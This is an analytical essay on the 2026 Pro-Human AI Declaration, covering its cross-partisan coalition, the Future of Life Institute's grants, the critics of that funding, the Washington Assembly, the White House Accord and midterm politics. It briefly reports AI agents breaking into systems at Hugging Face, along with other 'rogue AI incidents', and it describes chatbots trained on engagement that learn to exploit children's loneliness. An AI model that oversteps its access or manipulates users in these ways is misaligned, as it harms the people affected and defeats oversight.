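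*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) contrasts such a consensus with a "mere modus vivendi", an arrangement that rests only on the parties' interests. Two hostile states, for example, may keep a treaty while neither is strong enough to break it. Rawls thought a political order built that way could not be stable, since it was "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". People who accept a principle for moral reasons should keep accepting it when the balance of power shifts in their favor.

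The two theories differ in what people agree on. Sunstein wrote that he was mainly concerned with people who disagree on general principles but agree on individual cases, while Rawls was more interested in people who disagree on particulars but agree on abstractions. Rawls also expects citizens to connect the shared conception to their own doctrines, whereas Sunstein allows for people who have no theory at all, just as someone can know that bee stings hurt without knowing why.

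Most of the declaration fits one or other of Sunstein's types of agreement. "Shared Prosperity" is a principle that the signers accept but would disagree about how to apply, like the rule against murder. "Off-Switch" is closer to his endangered species example, a fairly definite rule that people can support for unrelated reasons. The declaration is not an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, because it contains no conception of justice for a whole society. The preamble's statement that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse" is abstract enough, but it does not settle who should have which rights or how to divide wealth.

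### How three camps could reach one rule on children

The "Child Protection" principle forbids companies from exploiting children or harming their wellbeing through AI interactions that create "emotional attachment or leverage". The arguments below are reconstructions, but each uses premises common in its camp.

A teachers' union might start from the view that schooling depends on relationships, because children work partly to please a teacher and to keep up with their friends. A companion chatbot competes with those relationships, and its maker earns more the longer a child uses it. The union would conclude that companies should not be free to sell such a product to children.

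A church might start from the belief that God made the child and entrusted the child to parents. On this view, only persons can give love, and a machine that imitates it deceives the child about one of the most important things in life. The church reaches the same rule without taking a view on schools or profits.

A safety researcher might focus on how developers train AI systems. If a company rewards a system for keeping users in conversation, the system may learn to exploit loneliness, even though no engineer intended it. Children are probably the easiest users to manipulate. The researcher would see this as a small, present-day case of a system pursuing its assigned goal at the expense of what people wanted. A rule against such manipulation would also be useful practice for controlling stronger systems.

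None of the three has to share the others' premises. The researcher can be an atheist and the pastor can oppose teachers' unions, but all three would ban an app designed to make a twelve-year-old depend on a simulated girlfriend. Seismic's results are consistent with this. Scores for its three messages about children varied less than those for any other theme, so the subject seems to persuade people whichever argument is used. In its June survey, 52% of parents were worried about their child forming a friendship with an AI, and 69% about a romantic relationship.

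The camps agree less about exceptions to the rule. Suppose a company sells a friendly chatbot that teaches Bible stories, and parents give their permission. The church might leave the decision to the parents, since its argument depended on their authority. The researcher would object that permission doesn't change what the system has learned to do, and would want to test it. The union might accept a similar chatbot as a reading tutor under a teacher's supervision, but not as a substitute for the teacher. A legislature writing the exceptions would have to choose between these views, and the camps could no longer ignore their different reasons for supporting the rule.

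Sunstein would not regard this as a defect, because he advised people to use the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the case and to move to deeper principles only when they must. Rawls's contrast between a principled consensus and a truce also applies. The union's reason for protecting children would remain if its political allies won Congress or the companies became friendlier. Its alliance against the companies is less secure, because an AI developer could offer the union a contract that protected its members' jobs and left everyone else to look after themselves.

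### Stix and Maas on agreement in AI policy

Five years before the declaration, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed this sort of agreement for AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They were concerned about a split between scholars who worked on present harms, such as biased software, and those who worked on the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They suggested that the two groups cooperate on particular policies, each for its own reasons. They considered such an agreement appropriate when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent.

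They supported the proposal with three historical examples: missile defense, nanotechnology, and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defenses agreed on concrete policy goals and built contacts with officials and with Soviet colleagues. Their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, let a public quarrel in 2003 turn their field into a caricature and missed a chance to influence policy. The missile case shows that a group can have influence without a complete common theory, but three examples can't prove a general rule, and scientists may have succeeded or failed for other reasons.

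Stix and Maas listed four promising areas: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from systems that manipulate people's perceptions. They named FLI as part of an existing coalition on military AI. The declaration covers manipulation at length, says nothing specific about autonomous weapons, and deals with disinformation mainly through labels. Stix and Maas also had less disagreement to overcome, because they were writing about scholars who mostly shared the aim of responsible AI policy, whereas the declaration's signers include people who would like to see each other out of public life.

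Stix and Maas's warnings apply to the declaration more directly than their examples do. An agreement of this kind can be brittle because the parties have not worked out its limits. It is also a stopgap, and reaching it too early may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The most serious danger is that the parties never agree on a policy at all. If they agree only on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they have given up arguing about their principles and gained nothing in return, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario".

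The declaration's 15 broad aims are open to that criticism. "AI development should prioritize solving real problems" is hardly more specific than Stix and Maas's example. The concrete demands are more specific, but still less so than the kind of policy Stix and Maas recommend, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. "Pre-Deployment Safety Testing" comes closest because it specifies which product to test, when to test it and several of the harms to look for.

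### Selection and FLI's grants

The least flattering explanation is that FLI picked people who already agreed with it. If so, agreement should be much higher among those people than among people it didn't pick.

The camps' views on AI did overlap, although FLI's selection of participants made their agreement look more complete than it was. FLI invited the guests to New Orleans, kept out the large developers, and drew many of its best-known endorsers from its own earlier statement, which largely explains the high approval in the room. Selection does not explain why FLI could find both a *War Room* correspondent and the head of the Progressive Democrats of America to invite. The groups that fought the ban on state AI laws in 2025 had come together for their own reasons, and pollsters with no connection to FLI have found support for AI safety rules in both parties.

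Money is a more awkward matter, because FLI funded several of the organizations that endorsed the declaration.

| Endorser | Amount | Purpose | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project | 2025 |
| PauseAI (its US branch) | $200,000 | Public awareness and community organizing | 2025 |
| Organized Intelligence | $174,000 | Latter-day Saint initiative on AI | 2025 |
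| Economic Security Project | Not stated | Technology policy campaign in Sacramento | 2025 |
| Young People's Alliance (its education fund) | Not stated | Youth-led, bipartisan AI framework | 2025 |
| New Polity | Not stated | Catholic event in Washington | 2026 |

The amount for PauseAI comes from the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026). A grant-search site's copy of the institute's page on its program for unions, parents and other groups lists the Economic Security Project and the Young People's Alliance as recipients. The copy runs names and projects together, so these two entries are less certain than the rest.

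The three known amounts add up to $924,000, about 3.5% of what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave to other charities in 2025. The table is probably incomplete, since FLI describes its list for that year as "some of the institutional grants" it made.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't seem to have required grant recipients to endorse the declaration. The Institute for Security and Technology, the Foresight Institute and the film company HITRECORD all received FLI money. None is listed as an endorsing organization, though people from all three signed. At least one recipient was also interested in the subject before it received funding. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a survey on AI companions and romance that Michael Toscano co-wrote for the Institute for Family Studies in 2024, before FLI funded the institute's project. The union projects that FLI describes involve a discussion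 platform and unions in Germany and Greece, and the descriptions don't mention the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA or the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.

The timing of FLI's religious grants deserves more criticism. The program offered up to $1.5 million, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Applications closed on 2 February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting, and FLI planned to choose the winners in May. When the declaration came out in March, a religious group could have been deciding whether to endorse it while FLI was judging the group's application. New Polity, whose magazine is on the list of signatories, won a grant, and so did a conference run by Organized Intelligence. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, won one without being on the list, which suggests that signing was not a condition. FLI could have avoided the question by announcing the grants before the declaration.

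The terms of these grants do fit the idea of agreement from different premises. FLI required every applicant to propose "red lines" that AI must not cross, but let each group choose its own. It barred recipients from using the money for lobbying or supporting candidates. FLI also gave examples of acceptable red lines, including the evangelical letter of May 2025 against uncontrollable machines, so applicants could easily tell what it hoped to hear.

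### The charge that donors manufactured the movement

More broadly, critics in the technology industry accuse rich people who fear superintelligence of creating the public's hostility to AI. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed that hostility on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of the president also say the "doomers" want rules that would favor Anthropic, some of whose early investors also funded AI safety groups.

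In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, published the most detailed version of this allegation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and careers, and many of its wealthy supporters give to AI safety. Wang's main case is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organize the letter, which appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

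Wang then traces the organizers' connections. One of Guidelight's leaders spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a foundation that had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. The other had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI. Encode endorsed the declaration, so this last connection is relevant to the coalition.

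The article shows that people who worry about AI know each other, share donors and can organize a letter in a week. This does not support its stronger claim. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in themselves, and the donors did not cause it. Some of the links are also very weak. A conference talk ten years earlier is poor evidence of a plan, and the Roots of Progress Institute exists to promote technological progress. Wang's evidence is about a letter by AI employees and does little to explain why Nader or the performers' union signed a different text four months earlier.

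FLI's own documents are better evidence for the critics. In its call for proposals to involve unions and other groups, FLI sought organizers who would "catalyze a movement that is impossible to ignore", and it was willing to fund large protests. It has also funded 30 projects by online creators through a program with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks, including the catastrophic ones the public finds hard to engage with. A parent who joined such a campaign because of chatbots could reasonably feel used on learning that its funders were mainly thinking about superintelligence.

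That complaint is weaker against the declaration, which lists the ban on superintelligence third, where any parent or pastor could read it. FLI answers the wider charge by saying that the worry already existed and only needed organizing. Allen, who has no reason to flatter FLI's donors, had warned the New Orleans guests that nobody could engineer a movement.

The history of AI safety funding supports Allen. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, mostly on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even after the pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If money could create public concern about whatever the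 donors chose, extinction should have become a popular cause. The donors seem instead to have adopted subjects that already angered the public. There would probably have been no declaration without the staff, meetings, advertising and common text they provided.

Some critics of the money are inside the coalition or close to it. Merve Hickok leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which endorsed the declaration. She told the Inquirer that the flood of money into opposing camps had polarized the field. Policymakers, she said, treated AI safety as a side to join or resist, while civil rights needed more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, raised nearly the opposite objection to the Stanford Review's. He denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many of them were too close to the companies to propose anything that would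 hurt them.

### Objections to working with opponents

Progressives have reason to object to signing anything with Steve Bannon. He went to prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena about the attack on the Capitol, and he campaigns for mass deportations. Many teachers in Randi Weingarten's union have students whose parents he wants to deport. A critic could say that appearing beside her makes him look like a reasonable man with one good cause. FLI makes this worse by using the unlikely pairing in its publicity, so that each signer lends some respectability to the others. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told the Inquirer that AI was "the only issue" on which people like Bannon and Nader were fighting for the same thing.

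Sunstein's theory does not fully answer this. He recommended leaving deep disagreements alone partly out of mutual respect, but he made an exception for "certain kinds of invidious or palpably confused abstractions". Progressives who regard Bannon's nationalism as invidious could accept the rest of the theory and still refuse to sit down with him.

Conservatives have their own version. Mike Pompeo, secretary of state in Trump's first term, called Weingarten "the most dangerous person in the world" in 2022 because of what he thought schools were teaching. A conservative who agrees with him will not want to strengthen her union. Independent oversight also needs officials, and a future Democratic administration would appoint them. Conservatives who believe that earlier campaigns against disinformation silenced them may expect an AI regulator to do the same, despite the "Liberty" principle. Sacks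 appealed to this fear when he accused Humans First of seeking power to censor.

Feminists had a similar argument in the 1980s. In 1984 the lawyer Catharine MacKinnon worked with conservative members of the Indianapolis city council on an ordinance that let women sue over pornography. She saw pornography as discrimination against women, while many of her allies saw it as indecent. Other feminists warned that the law would give conservatives a tool for censorship. The federal courts struck it down, so nobody learned how it would have been used, but the critics had identified the right problem, which is that allies who agree on a rule may still have much to fear from each other when one of them enforces it.

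The participants in New Orleans had an answer to such objections. Emilia Javorsky told Nguyen that she kept hearing people say they would not "have the luxury of debating" their other disagreements unless they got AI right. This argument is persuasive to someone who expects AI to take all control away from people, because immigration policy would then hardly matter. It is much less persuasive to a family facing deportation now, or to an endorser like Daron Acemoglu, who has predicted modest economic effects from AI.

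A more modest defense is that working together on one subject need not weaken opposition on others. In 2018, progressives who objected to racial injustice in prisons and conservatives who cared about cost and religious redemption jointly supported the First Step Act, which shortened some federal sentences. The Senate passed it by 87 votes to 12. Van Jones, a former adviser to Obama, worked on it with Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner. Some progressives attacked Jones for helping the administration, but he continued to oppose Trump on other issues. Unlike the declaration's signers, though, Jones and Kushner were working on a bill with definite terms, which each side could weigh against the drawbacks of working with the other.

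## From signatures to politics, March to December 2026

After the launch, the camps mostly went back to separate campaigns, and FLI looked for allies in public office. In March 2026 it partnered with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, who could sign or veto state bills. Term limits kept DeSantis out of that year's race for governor, so FLI could work with him with little risk of appearing to back a candidate. But he did not control his own party's legislators, and his bill on companion chatbots failed in the Florida House.

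On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers, campaigning on something the coalition had left out. The Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?* covered the proposal in the same issue as the declaration. Sanders also held a panel at the Capitol on 29 April with FLI's Max Tegmark, the Montreal researcher David Krueger and, by video link, scientists in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

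In May, Humans First, the group where Joe Allen works, sent its own letter on AI to President Trump with Steve Bannon's support. Trump's White House may well be more receptive to a letter from his own side than to one that Public Citizen has also signed. That month the AFL-CIO Tech Institute helped lead the appeal to Congress on behalf of workers, and the American Federation of Teachers called for a tax on large technology companies. None of these campaigns contradicted the declaration, but each asked for things that other endorsers had not agreed to.

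Anthony Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate organization whose name is easily confused with the declaration's. Its other founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, and it has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. It plans to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy, and to help countries other than the United States and China act together. Endorsing the declaration does not commit a group to working with the other signers.

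### Ekō's petition

The campaign group Ekō wants a million people to sign its public petition for the declaration. That would be more than seven times the 134,015 signatures on FLI's list for the 2025 superintelligence statement. According to the petition, the coalition asked for Ekō's help and will deliver the result to policymakers and company executives around the world. Ekō does not display a running total.

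Ekō has published several versions of its appeal. The harshest, *Pro Human Declaration*, claims that "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman are infiltrating" the government to keep AI unregulated. Musk did work for the Trump administration in 2025, but Altman has held no government post, and lobbying is not infiltration. Another version, which shares the title *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with the declaration itself, omits that charge but still names the two men and describes the public as test subjects in their laboratory. In both versions, Ekō complains that AI is being used to make the rich "even more filthy rich".

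Bannon calls the same billionaires oligarchs, so attacking them does not by itself make the petition left-wing. The surrounding arguments are more partisan. Ekō blames AI for higher healthcare bills, and one version of the petition says that AI "belongs to all of us", which a conservative could take as a case for public ownership. Glenn Beck seems unlikely to read this on the air, and the text is awkward for Richard Branson, a billionaire who signed the declaration. Ekō also named two people or companies in its opening sentence, although FLI had kept such names out of the principles.

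A milder page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, keeps the cross-party tone. It reprints the preamble and the first group of principles, names no billionaire, and asks governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships". Conservatives could sign this version, but Ekō also used the angrier ones, probably because anger works better on the progressives who make up most of its audience.

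This affects how much a million signatures would be worth. If most of them came from people who already support progressive causes, a Republican senator could dismiss them as coming from the other party's supporters. The form also accepts signers from any country, and senators care mainly about their own voters. A breakdown by state or a second petition run by a conservative group would be more useful to the coalition than a large worldwide total.

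### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI brought many of the camps back together on 15 September for the Pro-Human Assembly, a public event in Washington. Javaid (2026) writes in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* that the event was meant to convince Congress to work faster. The timing helped, because Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and several industry leaders had endorsed a slower pace of AI development over the preceding weekend. Trump still wanted to speed up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026).

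The program that Curi (2026) announced in *Scoop* included Coxon, Sanders, Bannon, and labor leaders such as Randi Weingarten. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who in 2025 had turned against the ban on state AI laws, was to speak, as was Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The religious speakers were Walter Kim and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. FLI also booked the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, whose company HITRECORD had received an FLI grant. The guests in New Orleans had met privately and could not be quoted by name, but these politicians were sharing a public program seven weeks before an election.

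Sanders told the audience, which included Trump supporters, that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been asleep under both parties. He also called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

Sanders and Bannon disagreed most sharply about China. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology at once and deal with regulation at home afterward. The United States could pursue both policies, as it did when it negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to Western technology. But each man's first step would make the other's harder. China has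 less reason to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to shut it out of the industry, and a treaty would probably require technical contacts that Bannon regards as a gift to the Communist Party. The declaration had avoided this dispute by not mentioning any country.

Blackburn and the unions disagreed about federal preemption. In December 2025 she had proposed a single federal rulebook for AI, with protections for children, creators, conservatives and communities. Unions and consumer groups have generally wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal ones. A strong federal law that set only a minimum standard could satisfy both, but AI companies want a national law mainly because it would replace state laws.

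Megan Garcia, who sued over her son's suicide, was worried about this kind of bargain. Blackburn is a lead sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Garcia supported Blackburn's main cause but did not want Congress to trade away state AI rules for it. She told Curi before the event that parents would not accept a good version of the act in exchange for "a bad AI law".

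Weingarten praised a new agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology. Unions usually work this way, negotiating terms with a company that goes on making its product, whereas Sanders wanted to ban one of the products altogether. Weingarten also hoped that Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and thought this could help "turn the tide" in the election. Bannon and Blackburn presumably wanted Republicans to win. Weingarten made her remarks in an interview rather than from FLI's stage, where partisan comments could have caused trouble for FLI, a charity that must stay out of elections.

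### The list of endorsers in December

By 5 December the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed 908 individuals and 313 organizations. The list already had about 310 entries for organizations in April, but some were duplicates that FLI may since have removed, so perhaps a dozen or two organizations joined in the next eight months. Nearly all the growth from the original 40 organizations came in the first weeks. Neither the Assembly nor a summer of alarming news about AI led many more to sign.

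The list of signatories did not keep growing all year, but this may not mean that the coalition lost support. The organizations most likely to sign had probably done so by April, and FLI may have put its effort into events and lawmakers after that.

The endorsement form asks for an institutional email address to help verify signers, which makes it harder for pranksters to add famous names, as they did with the 2023 pause letter. An address at a university or a union shows that someone works there, but not that they are authorized to sign on its behalf. A small consultancy with its own web domain passes the same check as a union with 1.8 million members. Ekō's petition asks only for a name, an email address and a country, so it would be a mistake to add its signatures to the 908.

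The site displays the logos of 42 organizations, apparently selected as the most important. They include FLI itself, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center campaigns against hate and false information on social networks, and many conservatives accuse it of censorship, so its appearance on the same page as Bannon's name is as unlikely as any combination from the launch.

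### Mustafa Suleyman's endorsement

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, signed between April and 5 December 2026. The site gives no date for his signature, but September is a plausible guess because he was publicly promoting very similar ideas then.

On 14 September, the day before the Assembly, Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI models. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes the code as centered on control of the models and "human primacy". Suleyman told Herrera that the leading laboratories should coordinate on safety and disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". He accepted that this would be difficult, because somebody had to find a neutral evaluator, define its job and settle the details with regulators. The declaration's demand for independent oversight raises the same problems, which the declaration doesn't discuss.

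Two days later he criticized the way Anthropic trains its model Claude. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he insisted AIs are not conscious and argued that Anthropic's approach could make AI impossible to control. This closely fits the "No AI Personhood" principle, so he had at least one strong reason of his own to sign. He also competes with Anthropic, and the argument suits Microsoft.

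His endorsement is harder to reconcile with his work on superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Axios that Microsoft's new team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. A month later he promised not to continue with any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). That promise leaves Microsoft, rather than scientists and the public, to judge whether its system is dangerous.

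FLI followed its own rule when it accepted his signature, because the text was already finished. An endorsement from inside the industry also weakens the complaint that only people who know nothing about building AI want these rules. But his signature could mean as little as the industry's support for the Asilomar principles.

The significance of Suleyman's signature depends largely on what he does when the declaration's principles become bills. It would mean a great deal if he publicly supported criminal penalties for executives, including himself. But he signed as an individual, and Microsoft is not among the organizations on the list. In 2025, it was among the companies that wanted the ban on state AI laws.

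### Laws and lawsuits that match the principles

Several official actions in 2026 resembled the declaration, but that is poor evidence that it influenced them. Similar laws came before the declaration, which may have drawn on them. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is not a person if they might mistake it for one, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. New York adopted its AI safety law in December 2025. Better evidence would be a sponsor who cited the declaration, wording taken from it, or several camps lobbying together for the same bill.

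| Measure in 2026 | Nearest principle | Evidence of the coalition's role |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's support for an AI kill switch, and the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress | Off-Switch | The idea is the same, but it is much older than the declaration |
| Illinois AI safety bill | Probably the principles on oversight and safety standards | Legislators probably began work before the declaration came out |
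| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | No Superintelligence Race | Tegmark had worked with Sanders, but the ban goes further than the principle |
| Lawsuit by eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | Child Protection; Developer Liability | The states used an earlier case against Meta as their model |
| White House Accord | Independent Oversight | It followed security breaches and the companies' own proposals |

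The Future of Life Institute's newsletter called the Illinois measure "America's strongest AI safety bill". Illinois legislators usually introduce bills in January or February, so they had probably started on this one before the declaration appeared on 4 March. Coalition members may still have helped the bill advance, since groups such as Public Citizen have long experience in state capitals. That would be a success for those groups, but they might have achieved it without the declaration.

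The lawsuit against OpenAI has a clearer origin. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the attorneys general followed the consumer-protection approach New Mexico had used against Meta, alleging that ChatGPT harmed minors. The parents in the coalition had wanted companies to answer for such harms in court, and the states were making OpenAI do so under existing law.

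Sanders's ban on superintelligence is the strongest case for influence. Tegmark had appeared at his April panel, and Common Dreams lists him among the experts for a briefing that Sanders had planned for senators on 16 September, the day after the Assembly. Casar, the House sponsor, spoke at the Assembly itself. The bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and pause advanced development until Congress has set up a system of federal regulation. (Common Dreams wrote before the Assembly that the two had already introduced it. Curi reported on the day of the event that they would do so the following week, which is more likely to be right.)

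But these links are to FLI and its founder, and do not show that the whole coalition had influence. Tegmark had been warning about superintelligence for a decade and could have briefed Sanders without the support of any union or pastor. The ban is also permanent, unlike the declaration's. Axios placed Sanders with the "doomers", who fear that very advanced AI could cause a literal apocalypse, and noted that his position does not fit the usual left-right divide. Stronger evidence of the coalition's influence would be Republicans supporting the bill because Bannon's listeners or evangelical leaders had asked them to.

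FLI had also begun to work through the courts. Its newsletter announced a new hub on AI litigation in the summer and a brief in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI in the autumn. Copyright was among the labor demands that the 33 principles had left out, so FLI had joined a dispute on which its coalition had no common position.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks after the Assembly, on 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors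 before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

An outside audit is a concession from an industry that had resisted outside control, but it falls well short of the declaration. The "Independent Oversight" principle calls for review before development begins, by a body with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". An auditor normally reports its findings and has no power to stop a product, and a company that hires its own auditor can replace it. The principle also rejects "industry self-regulation" by name, and commitments that companies can abandon without penalty are close to that.

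Hashim and Irwin report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and ordered a study of the risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up incident reporting. Good incident reports would help any future regulator, including one with the powers the declaration calls for. But the companies could cite the accord as a reason states don't need to pass their own laws.

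The White House faced stronger pressures than the Assembly, including the July break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so the order of events is not enough to credit the Assembly. Herrera reports that Sam Altman was already hinting at an agreement among the laboratories on 11 September, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his plan to slow development the next day. Both came before the Assembly. That weekend Trump dismissed the most alarming forecasts as exaggerated and blamed "negative forces".

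The companies had acted first, and the president followed. The coalition may have helped indirectly, by making it easier for a Republican president to sign something on AI safety when Bannon and evangelical leaders were asking for much more. This is plausible, but the series of break-ins by AI agents would have given the administration reason to act without them.

### Money and candidates in the midterms

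The super PAC Leading the Future had expected to dominate the debate over AI in the November midterms. It launched with more than $100 million in backing but reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a planned $25 million after the company's staff protested. By mid-October the PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left.

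The largest single use of that money was the $8.2 million Leading the Future spent opposing Alex Bores, one of the Assembly's speakers. Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, but the PAC gained little on policy because Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The PAC also spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

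Hashim and Irwin blame the PAC's troubles on several causes, including partisan moves that alienated its donors, anger among OpenAI employees, the summer's rogue AI incidents and new PACs on the other side. One of these new PACs, Public First, gave $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047, the safety bill that FLI backed in 2024. Anthropic funds Public First, so the election campaign for AI rules was partly funded by a company whose donations FLI refuses and which FLI kept out of the New Orleans meeting.

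This followed from the coalition's design. FLI could not support candidates, and Bannon and Weingarten would rarely have wanted the same ones, so others had to campaign in the elections, with their own donors and priorities. An endorser of the declaration could campaign for a candidate who opposed every principle in it, and nobody in the coalition had the authority to object.

Some candidates adopted positions close to the principles. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better versions of themselves. The declaration opposes both, and FLI had advertised in Michigan since February, but El-Sayed more likely got the idea from Sanders, who had endorsed him and proposed his own ban in early September.

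Even a victory for such a candidate would provide little evidence about the declaration, since far more voters gave priority to the cost of living than to AI. A Senate race also depends on the national mood, the president's popularity and the two candidates. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need to compare similar districts where candidates took different positions on it, or ask voters who changed their minds why they did.

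### When a diverse coalition helps

In her 2019 article *When Diversity Works*, the political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries to study whether unlikely allies get better results than similar ones. She reasoned that a diverse coalition signals broad support to politicians, but that its members have more trouble working together and may each be tempted to leave the effort to the others.

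Junk found that coalitions of similar groups were more likely to get what they wanted on obscure issues, while diverse coalitions did better on prominent ones. This makes sense because hardly anyone watches a committee settle a technical rule, so a few well-informed specialists may be enough. When voters are paying attention, politicians want to know who might be angry with them, and support from both churches and unions reassures them.

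If the same holds in the United States, the declaration came out at a bad time for a coalition like this one, and conditions improved as AI rose among voters' priorities in the autumn. But Junk studied coalitions lobbying on particular policy questions, where one can see who won. The declaration covers 33 subjects, and most of its endorsers have not lobbied together on any of them.

Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests*, published in 2020, is closer to the American case. Most bills in Congress die because a committee never takes them up. Lorenz studied which bills committee chairs choose, using interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Bills with support from many different kinds of interests were more likely to get committee consideration. A larger number of supporters did not help by itself, and neither did larger campaign contributions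 from them. Lorenz argues that chairs have little time and prefer bills that can survive the later stages, and that they treat varied support as a sign of which bills will.

This research suggests that the variety of camps in FLI's coalition matters more than whether its list has 313 organizations or 40. One large conservative membership group could add a lot, while a hundred more software consultancies would add almost nothing. Both researchers tried to account for other differences between the cases, but they could not assign coalitions to bills at random. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity may therefore come from the proposals themselves, since a sensible, popular proposal attracts varied supporters and is also easier to pass.

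Stopping a policy is also easier than creating one. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 federal policy issues for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found that policy on most of them had not changed after four years. This tendency favored many of the declaration's later endorsers in 2025, because they were defending the states' existing freedom to regulate AI. It now works against them, since most of the 33 principles would require Congress to act.

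To get the benefit that Lorenz describes, the camps would have to support one bill together. A bill on children and chatbots is the obvious candidate, since it matches one of the declaration's most popular principles and each camp has its own reasons to support it. But the history of Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act suggests that joint support might not be enough to pass such a bill. Parents' groups campaigned for the act with support from both parties, and in July 2024 the Senate passed a package containing it 91 to 3. The House never voted on that package, and more than two years later Garcia was still asking Congress for a good version of the act.
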